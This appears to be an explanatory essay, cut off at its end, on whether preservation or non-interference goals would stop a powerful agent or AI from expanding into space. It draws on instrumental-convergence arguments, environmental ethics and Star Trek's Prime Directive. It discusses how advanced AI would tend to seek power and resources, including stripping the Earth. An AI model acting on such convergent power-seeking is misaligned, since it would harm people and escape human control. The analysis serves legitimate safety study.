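# Non-interference and preservation as final goals: would they keep a powerful agent from expanding into space?

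## What it takes for a goal to forbid expansion

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A preservation goal is a final goal that some place or thing remain untouched or unspoiled, for example that a valley stay wild or that the Moon keep its present surface. A non-interference goal is a final goal that some beings or processes follow their own course without outside influence. People hold values of both kinds, usually alongside many others. According to a well-known argument, nearly any goal gives a powerful agent, whether an artificial mind or a future civilization, reason to expand, that is, to spread to other planets, stars or galaxies and use or control the matter and energy there. An agent that wanted those places to stay as they are seems to be an exception.

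### Why most goals favour expansion

The argument starts from the difference between final goals and instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve a final goal. A traveller, for example, may buy a train ticket only to reach a destination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based two theses on this difference in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve one goal as well as another. A highly intelligent machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent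 for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom lists the renunciation of material acquisitiveness among the traits that people associate with wisdom but cannot simply assume a superintelligence would have. Great intelligence doesn't rule that trait out either.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

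Expansion into space follows from the last two. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose and needs far less effort to get more of them. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from what it finds. Launching one successful probe is roughly all an agent must do to acquire a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Because this takes so little effort, even a marginal use for the resources is reason enough to expand. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to harvest the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to compute better ways of running the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. Discounting the future does little to prevent expansion, because an agent would discount the resources needed to send a probe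 a hundred million years from now by the same factor as what the probe would gain.

Bostrom's argument applies mainly to an agent without serious rivals. An agent that arrives late may find the accessible resources already taken, and one without cheap spaceflight may find expansion not worth the investment. Under these conditions, Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a test for when a goal implies using every available joule of energy. A goal implies this if for every plan there is a better plan that uses one more joule. A goal that forbids expansion must therefore fail this test, which means that at some point the plan that uses less must be the better one.

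### A universe in regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They imagine a universe of *n* regions, each in some state at each moment. The agent has a pool of resources, which include technology as well as matter and energy. At every time step it allots resources from the pool to the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allotted there. The action and the region's current state together determine the region's next state and which resources come back. An action may use up the resources put in, return them, or yield new ones. Whatever comes back joins the unspent resources in the pool for the next step. The model can represent space travel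 by giving the agent no effective actions in distant regions until it has obtained and spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and the agent follows whichever feasible strategy leads to the final state with the highest total. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool. That is how the agent can come to have a use for a region it does not care about.

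In the model, the agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action within a region that may need resources up front but eventually yields more than it uses, as solar panels do. Three easy theorems follow.

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there does not get in the way of its best plan elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Taking them costs the agent nothing.
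2. If those resources would make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
3. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, if it does not care enough. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that any change in the region could make to the agent's utility. If the resources would raise utility elsewhere by more than Δuᵢ, every optimal strategy still extracts them.

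Plentiful resources elsewhere would not change this. Some writers have suggested that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because space holds so much more energy than the Earth, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent can take both. To show that it would spare the Earth, one must show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They find this hard to believe, because a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules in biomass.

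The exception is in the third theorem. They write that an agent will refrain only if its utility function over the region "strongly disincentivizes those actions." Suppose, for example, that an agent can reach 100 units of utility elsewhere without lunar material, and that it gives the Moon 10 units only in its present condition. If mining the Moon would raise the total elsewhere to 120, the agent mines, because leaving the Moon alone would give it only 110. If mining would raise the total elsewhere only to 105, it leaves the Moon alone. Caring about the region is therefore not enough. The agent must value the region's present condition more than what the region's resources would add to its other goals.

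Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the first half of that point with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that read 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X, or it can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. If a region's weight is zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to improve, the agent burns every cell in the region, or all but one. If the weight is positive, it burns cells or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains. They conclude that whatever this agent's values are, it does not leave the region alone.

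That is right for the agents in the toy world but somewhat too strong as a general lesson. Every agent in the Bit Universe wants 1s, and no setting of the weights makes it want a region to stay as it was. The general model does allow such a utility function, but it represents a preservation goal imperfectly because it scores only the final state. An agent with this utility function would lose no utility by mining the Moon if it could put back every stone afterwards. Anyone who thinks a rebuilt Moon is not an untouched one has a goal about the Moon's history, which the model can't represent.

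### Having no reason to expand, and having a reason not to

A goal can give an agent a reason to expand, no reason to expand, or a reason not to. The last two are different, but they are easy to confuse because one might expect either to keep an agent at home. Three agents illustrate the difference: one makes paperclips, one wants a single finished proof of a theorem, and one wants the Moon untouched.

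In the simple case of a paperclip maker, Arbital supposes that the stars within reach would yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips. Any plan that leaves some of those stars unused would make fewer.

Even an agent with a finite goal, such as finding one proof, can have reason to expand. The proof may be hard to find. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Once the agent has a proof, it can always use more resources to become a little surer that the proof is correct. Bostrom makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep acquiring resources to recount them and recheck them against the specification. Arbital's example is a machine that wants one button to stay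 pressed. If one plan keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999, another can raise that to 0.9999 by using up one more star.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish open-ended preferences from ones that an agent can satisfy completely. They add that a superintelligence would prefer more reliable ways of reaching its goals, whatever those goals are. This preference for reliability leads the proof-seeker to expand into space. Its final goal gives it no reason to want stars for their own sake, or even to want a great deal of anything, but it can always use more resources to increase safety and certainty.

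Still, the proof-seeker's motive for expanding is weak. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps testing only so long as testing has no relevant downside and no other action promises more. Each round brings a smaller gain than the last, so a small reason against expansion would eventually outweigh it, though it would hardly affect the paperclip maker. Arbital allows for this combination, saying that an agent might take only the minimum it needs if it can satisfy its goals within a bounded region, with bounded effort, and its utility function also penalizes its impact on the world. According to Arbital, both properties are necessary, and few utility functions have them by default.

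The agent that wants the Moon untouched would defeat its own goal by mining it for material. Arbital gives a similar example: if a particular oak tree is extremely valuable to you, you will not cut it down for wood, even if many other goals you might have had would be served by doing so. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that a superintelligence might decline to develop a technology because one of its final values requires it to abstain.

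An agent that wants only to keep the Moon pristine has a reason to leave the Moon alone, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the solar system. There, it has the same incentives to expand as Bostrom's agent whose goals concern only its home planet. Mars could supply material for defences, and the asteroid belt could supply computers to plan them. A distant civilization might one day send miners to the Moon, so the agent has some reason to claim distant territory first. It could end up controlling a galaxy to protect the Moon. To forbid expansion in general, a preservation goal has to cover more or less everywhere the agent could go. Alternatively, the agent's goal could be not to meddle itself, whatever others do, which is a different kind of value with its own difficulties.

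An agent may leave a place alone only because it can't reach it, so we can test whether a goal restrains an agent only in places the agent can reach. Alex Turner, on his site TurnTrout, describes a universe in two halves with no causal contact between them. A machine in one half has no instrumental reason to seek power over people in the other, since nothing it does can affect them.

### How much the theorems prove

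The philosopher David Thorstad argues that results of this kind establish much less than people have thought. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that certain means would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those means, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity for good. He thinks the first claim does not establish the others, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own aims, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also doubts arguments that count possible goals, since the number of bad values an agent might have had is weak evidence of how easily a carefully trained one could have acquired them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) addresses the regional model. He finds it plausible, but not especially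 novel, that an agent with no concern for a region will strip it. The weights on the regions come from outside the model, presumably from human designers, who could make the weight on the human region large. Familiar devices from moral philosophy and decision theory, such as constraints on maximizing, risk aversion and bounded utility, might also block the trades in the third theorem.

These are fair objections to a conclusion about human disempowerment, but they have less force against a conclusion about empty space. Ordinary decency is a reason not to rob a bank because robbery has victims, whereas mining a lifeless asteroid has none. An agent with every scruple Thorstad mentions, but no concern for untouched rock, would have no reason to leave the asteroid alone. Bounding the agent's utility would not be enough either, since the button-presser's utility is bounded (a probability cannot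 exceed 1) and it still uses up stars. If anything, Thorstad's point about competing values makes preservation and non-interference more relevant, since those are the values that would have to compete with expansion into empty space.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial defence of convergence that reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He considers an agent whose final goals are unknown to us, and counts it as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the other in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney warns that real options often cannot be ranked in this way, although the result becomes more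 informative where nearly absolute power is attainable. He also notes that the choice is no longer certain if the agent might have an arbitrarily strong intrinsic aversion to seeking power. He expects the weaker tendency to remain, because an observer who knows nothing of an agent's values should think such an aversion as likely as an attraction.

That even-handedness is reasonable under total ignorance, but real agents acquire their values through some process, and knowing what it is may change the odds. The exception is therefore possible in principle, and its importance depends on three questions. The first is whether the goal is coherent, since an agent that wants things undisturbed will disturb something whenever it acts. The second is whether the goal is stable under reflection, so that the agent would keep it after learning more, reasoning further and becoming able to change its own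 values. The third is how likely training, especially training on human writing, is to produce such a goal with enough weight to prevail over whatever else the agent wants.

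## Valuing untouched nature, on Earth and on lifeless worlds

Environmental ethics became a recognized branch of philosophy in the early 1970s. Many of its founders held that forests, rivers and wild animals have intrinsic value, meaning value apart from any use people make of them. An agent that valued nature in this way would have a goal of preserving it. But almost everything a spacefaring agent could reach is, as far as anyone knows, lifeless, so this goal would do little to restrain expansion unless it also covered rock, ice and gas. Not all the arguments for valuing forests apply to lifeless matter.

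### The last man

The philosopher Richard Routley presented the best-known of these arguments to the World Congress of Philosophy in 1973. Lamb (2018) reconstructs it in *The Last Man*. One man has survived the collapse of the world system and goes about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant", perhaps painlessly. Routley meant the case as a counterexample to what he called the freedom principle, which says that people should be able to do what they wish, provided that they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. He thought this principle was at the core of Western ethics.

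1. The last man harms nobody else, because nobody else is left, and he does not harm himself.
2. The freedom principle therefore permits what he does.
3. What he does is wrong.
4. So the freedom principle is false, and an ethics built on it needs replacing.

The argument depends on the judgement that the man acts wrongly, which Routley treats as evident. Lamb points out that the case establishes less than later writers have drawn from it. It shows that there must be environmental grounds for judging actions, but not what they are. Routley did not infer that trees have rights, and the original example doesn't mention intrinsic value. The case does rule out one explanation of why the act is wrong, that the plants and animals were useful to people, since there will be no more people.

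Some critics accept that the last man acts wrongly but think the wrong lies in him. Attfield (2008) writes in *The Ethics of the Environment* that John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested he violates a human ideal and so harms himself. Others reply that something must make his behaviour vandalism in the first place. This is a good reply, because a man who breaks up a rotten crate for no reason is not a vandal, and the difference between him and the last man seems to lie in what each destroys.

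Routley's last-man case involves destroying living things. Donald Scherer, as Attfield summarizes him, later tried similar thought experiments on whole planets, including a lifeless one. Scherer's planet Flora has organisms that repair and reproduce themselves, and Fauna has organisms that can also move and perceive. He thought most people would see something wrong in destroying either. His third planet, Lifeless, has only instrumental value, and he found nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying it. If most people share that judgement, the intuition behind the last-man case doesn't extend to lifeless planets, where an argument against expansion needs it to apply.

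In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, and rational to act to bring it about. Henry Sidgwick had earlier written that no one would think this rational. Moore's beautiful world consists largely of mountains, seas, stars and sunsets, so his argument applies to lifeless things, but it offers them little protection. As Lamb records, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, and by 1912 he had given up the view that beauty alone has intrinsic value. An agent with his 1903 values would presumably turn unseen worlds into homes for beings who could admire beauty. It would also have no reason to prefer a natural landscape to an equally beautiful artificial one.

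### Why a perfect copy falls short

Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), argues that there is such a reason. He imagines a company that wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore them afterwards. The company relies on what he calls the restoration thesis, that later creating something of equal value makes up for destroying what was there. Elliot grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody could detect the repair. His case against the thesis is this:

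1. How a thing came to exist can be part of its value.
2. Part of what people value in wild places is that they are natural, which for Elliot means roughly "unmodified by human activity".
3. However exact the restoration, the restored place has a different origin.
4. So it lacks part of the value of the original.

Elliot supports the claim about origins with three examples. In one, the local council wants to lay a sewer where a fragile sculpture stands in your garden, and offers an indistinguishable replacement. In another, you are given a Vermeer for your birthday, then learn that it is an exact replica of one that no longer exists. In a third, you learn that a delicate carving you treasure is made from the bone of someone killed for the purpose. Learning the truth about the painting or the carving doesn't change the object, but you value it differently, and Elliot thinks you are right to.

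He adds a series of cases about John, who loves wilderness. A captor wires John to a machine that simulates a wilderness hike. Then someone takes him to a convincing plastic forest, and finally to a real forest replanted on a strip mine. Each case improves on the last, but John always gets less than he wants, even if he never finds out. John values a certain kind of place with a certain kind of past, and a pleasant state of mind can't replace that.

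Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with art forgery. He argues for judging two kinds of restoration separately, one of which he calls malicious. Elliot himself concedes that nature is not a work of art, and that judging art involves judging an artist's intentions. The comparison with paintings may well be weak for that reason, but the bone carving example doesn't depend on it, because the killing spoils the carving, whatever the carver's style.

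An agent with a value of this kind would not count a rebuilt Moon as untouched. But Elliot does not think everything natural is worth keeping. Disease is natural, and he allows that turning an "utterly barren, ecologically bankrupt landscape" into something richer may be a good thing. Many people would describe Mars that way. He also defines the natural only in terms of human activity, which is enough for disputes about sand mining in Australia. But a machine that took this definition literally could send its own robots anywhere, and the places they changed would still count as natural.

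### Planets as "nature's projects"

So a defender of lifeless worlds has to show that they contain something worth preserving. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston tried to do so in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986), which starts from the idea that nature is inventive. Matter collects into stars, planets, canyons and crystals, each with a form and a history, and Rolston calls these nature's projects. He holds that there is value wherever there is positive creativity, because "It is productive power, not merely experiential power, that produces value." A thing has what he calls formed integrity if it stands out from its surroundings as a distinct product of such creativity. Jupiter has formed integrity, so on his view humans ought to preserve it for what it is, whether or not it ever supports life or interests anybody.

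He turns this into six rules for explorers. They should respect:

- any natural place "spontaneously worthy of a proper name";
- exotic extremes, such as volcanoes that erupt ammonia and water;
- places of historical value, such as Callisto, a moon of Jupiter whose ice has kept a record of bombardment four billion years ago;
- places of active or potential creativity;
- places of aesthetic value;
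- places that transform human perspectives.

Rolston sees a little value in every rock and cloud, but too little and too widely spread to guide action, so he relies largely on the proper-name rule to decide which places count. He takes a name as a sign that a place has enough identity of its own, unless mapmakers attached the name merely for convenience. He thinks military commanders should not blow up Phobos, a moon of Mars, or Jupiter's Great Red Spot to test their weapons "without overriding justification". On our Moon, he would consider letting engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the plain of Mare Imbrium, but not in the rayed crater Tycho, which has more historical interest.

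The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan derives a stricter rule from Rolston's idea. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, quotes the maxim of Sullivan's "planetocentric ethics" (2013): "Cause neither physical nor biological harm to any planetary body and its ecosystems". (Biological harm includes contamination by microbes on spacecraft, which space agencies try to limit.) Sullivan compares planets and moons to species. He thinks each is unique and has intrinsic value as part of the Solar System. He opposes terraforming Mars (re-engineering it to suit life from Earth) because humans lack, and will probably continue to lack, the knowledge and wisdom to help a planet reach its "fullest potential". Any attempt would also destroy a natural experiment that scientists could have observed.

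Those last two reasons apply much less to a very powerful agent than to present-day humans. Such an agent might have the knowledge that Sullivan says we lack, and might record everything of scientific interest on Mars before starting work. Only the claim about intrinsic value would then give it a reason to stay away.

Many of these proposals take as their practical model the United States Wilderness Act of 1964, which defines wilderness partly as a place where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain" (quoted in Elvis and Milligan 2018, *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*). In 2004 Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck applied the idea to Mars with a system of planetary parks. Nobody may leave spacecraft parts or waste in a park, or land an unmanned spacecraft there. Visitors must come on foot or by surface vehicle along set routes, or land by rocket in set areas,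 and they must sterilize the outside of every suit, vehicle and machine. Elvis and Milligan suggest parts of the canyon system Valles Marineris and the volcano Olympus Mons as candidates. They doubt some of the details, such as the ban on unmanned landers, which would surely pollute less than crewed ones. They also note that rules for special sites may not be enough if a whole planet deserves protection. This limitation is important here because an agent could obey every park rule and still industrialize the rest of Mars.

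### Can a rock matter?

The obvious objection is that a lifeless rock has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it and there seems to be nothing to protect. Rolston agrees that nothing on a dead planet can be afraid, disappointed, hurt or satisfied, but he denies that value requires any of this. He thinks it arrogant for creatures who arrived so late to suppose that nothing had value until they came to value it. Others say that "moral" and "value" by definition apply only to humans and their concerns. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, answer that ordinary usage does not restrict the words in this way, so the definition assumes what its defenders need to prove.

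These replies show that the objection rests on a disputable premise. They don't show that the premise is false, and someone who looks at a barren crater and sees nothing of value there will find little in Rolston to change his mind. There is a further difficulty in Rolston's own position. If creativity is what has value, it is hard to see why building should count for less than erosion. He calls the human mind and hand the epitome of creativity, and says that respect for it "licenses the exploration and even the exploitation of space". (A dead planet does at least escape one complaint about wild nature, that it is full of suffering animals.)

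Another objection is that intrinsic value is obscure. Critics ask what sort of property it could be, how anyone could detect it and why it should move anyone to act. Attfield replies that calling a creature's condition intrinsically valuable just means that there is a reason to protect or promote it that does not derive from anything else. Katie McShane explains intrinsic value through certain attitudes towards things that we could not do without. Neither account requires a special faculty of intuition. But Attfield's account concerns the condition of creatures, so someone could accept it and still deny that asteroids have intrinsic value.

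The obscurity matters less for an agent's behaviour than it does in philosophy, because an agent can want the Moon untouched without a theory of why that is worth wanting, just as a machine could want to count sand. The objection matters more if the agent examines its goals and drops those it cannot justify.

Likavčan argues against seeing worlds as separate and pristine. He contrasts a conservationist paradigm, which treats space as wilderness and calls for non-interference, with a constructivist one, which treats the Solar System as a construction site. Planets have never been isolated from one another. The meteorite ALH84001, found in Antarctica in 1984, came from Mars. Samples that a spacecraft brought back from the asteroid Bennu contain 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses and all five of the bases from which DNA and RNA are built. On this view, we should care for the Solar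 System as a whole, and human activity continues a process that began before there were planets. Conservation is one way of taking part in that process, since a nature reserve exists because people designed it and passed laws that they enforce.

Sullivan had anticipated the point about meteorites. He replied that material moving between planets by itself does not violate their value, whereas human influence does. Likavčan finds this unwarranted because it separates humans from everything else that happens in the Solar System. But Sullivan's distinction does not need any deep division between humans and nature. Lightning burns forests, and we still distinguish lightning from arson. Elliot also had an answer to the claim that reserves are artefacts: a fence around a forest does not break the forest's continuity with its past, and preventing damage is different from repairing it. (Managing what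 goes on inside the fence is another matter.)

Likavčan is more convincing about what follows from weighing the reasons case by case. He keeps strict precautions for Mars to manage the risk to possible Martian life, and leaves room for projects that would enrich life elsewhere. McKay (2013), a planetary scientist at NASA, and a co-author go further and propose an ethic of protecting and expanding the richness and diversity of life. In a lifeless galaxy, this ethic would lead to the opposite conclusion from Sullivan's view, though the two may sound similar.

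### The one-eighth principle

Elvis and Milligan, an astrophysicist and an ethicist, make the most precise proposal for leaving space alone, and it does not depend on intrinsic value. They argue that while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. "Exploitable" excludes the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to remove. The limit applies to the total, so restraint elsewhere can offset heavy use of one asteroid.

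They use a "thin" concept of wilderness, which rules out treating a place as a resource but allows some human impact, including visits and on-site scientific study. A stricter concept would be of little use on Earth, where human activity has already affected every place to some degree, and they expect the same to be true of the surfaces of the Moon and Mars by the end of this century.

One eighth is a generous allowance, because one eighth of the main asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times the Earth's iron reserves. Elvis and Milligan put the belt's mass at about 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes and assume that 30% of it is iron, as in the Earth as a whole, which gives roughly 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron. The United States Geological Survey put the Earth's iron reserves at 82 billion tonnes in 2017. Without the four largest asteroids, which hold about 60% of the belt's metal, one eighth of the remaining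 iron would still be some 600,000 times those reserves.

Growth would use up that eighth quickly. Iron production has risen about a thousandfold in the 200 years since the early Industrial Revolution, doubling about every 20 years (about 3.5% growth a year). If a space economy grew at the same rate, it would reach the one-eighth mark after about 400 years, because a millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings. Elvis told Scientific American, in *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, that he had hoped for something like 10,000 years. The 400-year estimate in effect starts from the present scale of mining on Earth, so an industry that began with a single small asteroid would take longer.

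Once use reaches an eighth, only three doublings remain before everything is used, and each takes 20 years. People would have 60 years to halt growth that had gone on for centuries, against opposition from powerful interests. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but at this rate it would add only about 60 years. Elvis and Milligan chose one eighth because they think people would need at least two doublings to stop in time, while a much earlier limit would make the forecast too sensitive to errors in the growth rate. After a century, for example, an economy growing at 3.5% a year is 31 times its original size, compared with 19 times at 3%.

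Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who has worked on protecting other worlds, told Scientific American that he likes the general approach but thinks it is too early to set numbers. Milligan himself calls the principle a "conversation shaper".

The reason behind the number matters more for a powerful agent. Elvis and Milligan state that their primary concern is resource depletion, not protecting nature from human activity. They would allow people to set the principle aside if growth stopped for good or could be reliably stopped at any chosen time. They also treat the Solar System as closed, because they see no practical way to reach another one without new physics. An agent that could control its own growth would meet the condition for setting the principle aside, and if it could also send probes to other stars, the Solar System would not be closed to it. For such an agent, keeping material in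 reserve would be a prudent way to serve its other goals, not a final goal that opposed expansion.

### How much expansion each view rules out

| View | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Routley | Some worthwhile parts of the Earth's surface, even against "improvement" | Use of the rest; he says little about other worlds |
| Elliot | Naturalness, as one value among several | Anything with enough to be said for it, perhaps including the transformation of barren land |
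| Cockell and Horneck | Selected parks | Everything outside the parks |
| Rolston | Distinctive places and phenomena | Ordinary rock and dust, and distinctive places where there is an overriding reason |
| Elvis and Milligan | Seven eighths of the Solar System's exploitable material, while growth is exponential | The remaining eighth, and possibly more once growth is under control |
| Sullivan | Every planetary body | Harmless visits and, read literally, stars and gas clouds |
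| Likavčan | Whatever there is good reason to conserve, case by case | Any construction that survives the same weighing |

Only Sullivan's maxim comes close to banning expansion. Most of the others allow an agent to weigh what expansion destroys against what it gains. The result depends on how much the agent cares about preservation and on how the gains change as it expands further.

A simple calculation, the author's own illustration and not taken from any source, makes this clearer. Let *x* be the share of the cosmos that an agent develops, from 0 to 1, and let the agent value the result at

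V(x) = √x − b·x.

The term √x is the benefit, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly because the agent meets its most important needs first. The term *b*·x is the loss of untouched nature, where *b* is the weight the agent gives that loss. If *b* is 1, developing everything would do exactly as much harm as good.

Developing a little more brings a benefit of 1/(2√x) per unit and does *b* units of harm. The agent should continue until the two are equal, which happens when the developed share, x, reaches 1/(4b²). If *b* is 1, it develops 25% of the cosmos. If *b* is 5, so that developing everything would do five times as much harm as good, it still develops 1%, which is a vast number of stars. The best share shrinks as *b* grows but never reaches zero, because the benefit per unit rises without limit as x approaches zero.

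If the benefit is proportional to the share developed, say a·x, the agent develops everything if *a* is greater than *b* and nothing if *a* is smaller. The paperclip maker is like this, since its last star is worth as many paperclips as its first. A preservation goal either stops it completely or has no effect, and a small change in the weights could switch the result.

An agent can also stay at home because the first step outward benefits it too little. Suppose it already controls a share *h* of the cosmos, so that its benefit from further development is √(h + x). It will then stay at home if the weight *b* is at least 1/(2√h). If *h* is one millionth, *b* has to be at least 500. A single solar system is a far smaller share than that, so an agent that controls only one would need an even greater weight to stay. The agent that wants one finished proof has such a weak motive to expand that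 a much smaller weight might keep it at home.

In this kind of trade, then, a weighted preservation value usually limits expansion without preventing it. An absolute prohibition prevents it, because it sets *x* at zero however large the benefit. But few people who value untouched worlds seem to want a rule that strict. If "planetary body" includes asteroids, Sullivan's maxim taken as an absolute would forbid blowing up one that was on course to hit the Earth. Elvis and Milligan think that sufficiently weighty considerations would probably override the protection of any particular object. Much weaker considerations would be enough for an ordinary asteroid than for the only known remnant of extraterrestrial life, where they say the considerations might have to be "fictionally extreme" before anyone sacrificed it for a resource.

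## Leaving other civilizations alone: the Prime Directive and its real counterparts

Unlike rocks and forests, people have plans of their own. A non-interference goal concerns those plans, or the history they belong to, more than the physical condition of their planet. The best-known example comes from *Star Trek*, the American science fiction series that began in 1966. Its heroes serve in Starfleet, which explores and defends space for a union of planets called the Federation. Starfleet's highest rule, the Prime Directive, forbids crews to interfere with the development of other societies.

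### What the Prime Directive forbids

Characters quoted the rule in various forms for decades before an episode set in 2383 displayed its text. *Prime Directive*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia Memory Alpha, reproduces its two sections. One covers civilizations below a set level of technological or social development, which in most episodes means those without warp drive, the series' form of faster-than-light travel. Crews may not tell such people who they are or why they have come, interfere with the planet's "social, cultural, or technological development", or mention space, other worlds or advanced civilizations. The other section covers societies that have reached the set level or already know about these things. Crews must study such a society's laws and traditions before dealing with it and respect any limits it sets, and they still may not interfere with its social development.

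Memory Alpha's list of what counts as interference includes handing over technology or scientific knowledge, supporting one faction against another, and helping a society escape the consequences of its own actions. It also includes saving a society from a natural disaster, even one that would kill everyone, unless the society has warp drive and has formally asked for help.

The Prime Directive binds Starfleet and the merchant marine but not ordinary Federation citizens, and Starfleet crews may not forcibly remove a citizen who is changing an alien culture. It therefore limits what Starfleet's own crews do but sets no limit on the total amount of interference in the galaxy.

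Officers swear to die rather than break the directive, but it has many exceptions. A crew may repair earlier contamination, answer a general distress call, or act where another power has already interfered. Captain Kirk destroyed the computers that ruled two societies, reasoning that the directive protected only a "living, growing culture". A secret order suspends the directive if a crew needs to destroy a dangerous molecule called Omega. Dozens of writers needed plots, so we shouldn't expect the rules to be consistent. Still, Kirk's exception would be worrying in a real rule, because an officer who dislikes how a culture is developing could decide that it isn't developing at all and so isn't protected.

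### Metalaw

Lawyers had begun proposing rules for dealing with aliens a decade before the series. Andrew Haley, who represented the American Rocket Society at international congresses on spaceflight, coined the word "metalaw" in 1956. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) records his definition of it as "the law governing the rights of intelligent beings of different natures". Haley thought the Golden Rule was dangerous between species, because treating aliens as we would like to be treated might injure or kill them. He proposed instead doing unto others as they would have you do unto them. He also held that a ship should land on an inhabited world only if the landing would injure neither side and the inhabitants had invited it. He thought it "would be better to destroy mankind" than to let anyone violate these conditions.

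*Making Outer Space Legal* (Radulescu, 2025, preprint) connects these ideas with a more immediate problem. The United States wanted its satellites to be free to fly over other countries, and Haley wanted to keep states from claiming all the space above their territory. The possibility of other intelligent beings helped him argue that lawyers could not simply extend earthly law upward. He also appealed to the sixteenth-century Spanish jurists who had defended the rights of American peoples against the conquistadors.

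Under Haley's rule, we should give aliens medicine if they want it. The Prime Directive usually forbids this, so Haley's rule is not one of non-interference. E. Conrad Miller's 1962 proposal, which Freitas lists among several dozen of this kind, is much closer to the Prime Directive. Miller proposed that nobody should contact a planet with intelligent life until its inhabitants had achieved spaceflight, and that travellers should exchange no object or written material beyond either side's technical competence. The resemblance doesn't show that *Star Trek*'s writers had read Miller, because novelists had already had similar ideas. In Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), superior beings hide from less advanced ones to protect the latter's independence of mind, as Michaud notes in *The Prime Directive* (2015). Varoufakis, in *Star Trek* (2025), reads the directive as an anti-imperialist principle,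 broadcast to Americans during the Vietnam War.

The phrase "prime directive" originally stood for nearly the opposite of non-interference. SF Encyclopedia's *Prime Directive* traces it to a 1947 Jack Williamson story in which robots insist on carrying out their instruction to serve people and guard them from harm.

The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan worked out the most detailed metalaw in 1970. He derived eleven ranked rules from Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules that could hold for everyone. Under these rules, every species has equal rights, self-determination and a claim to its own living space. Each must avoid harming the others and must repair any damage it does. But no species has to obey a rule if doing so would amount to suicide, which reverses Haley's view that humanity should perish first. Fasan also gives the preservation of one species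 priority over the development of another, and he treats helping others as an ethical principle, not a legal duty.

Bohlander argues in *Metalaw* that Haley's revised Golden Rule breaks down when each side must follow the other's wishes. He adapts an example in which aliens customarily enslave and eat the losers of a war and expect their human allies to join in. The humans would ask to be excused, and the rule does not settle whose wishes prevail. Bohlander adds that Fasan's provisions for self-defence and self-preservation might together justify exterminating another species, and that there is no higher authority to decide disputes. According to Doak (2026), international law contains some rules that could apply to contact with extraterrestrials but still leaves many important questions unresolved.

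### Harm, self-determination and ignorance

People who defend non-interference tend to give three reasons together: contact does harm, a people has a right to choose its own course, and outsiders know too little to help. These reasons lead to different conclusions about whether an outsider should secretly save a civilization that is about to die out.

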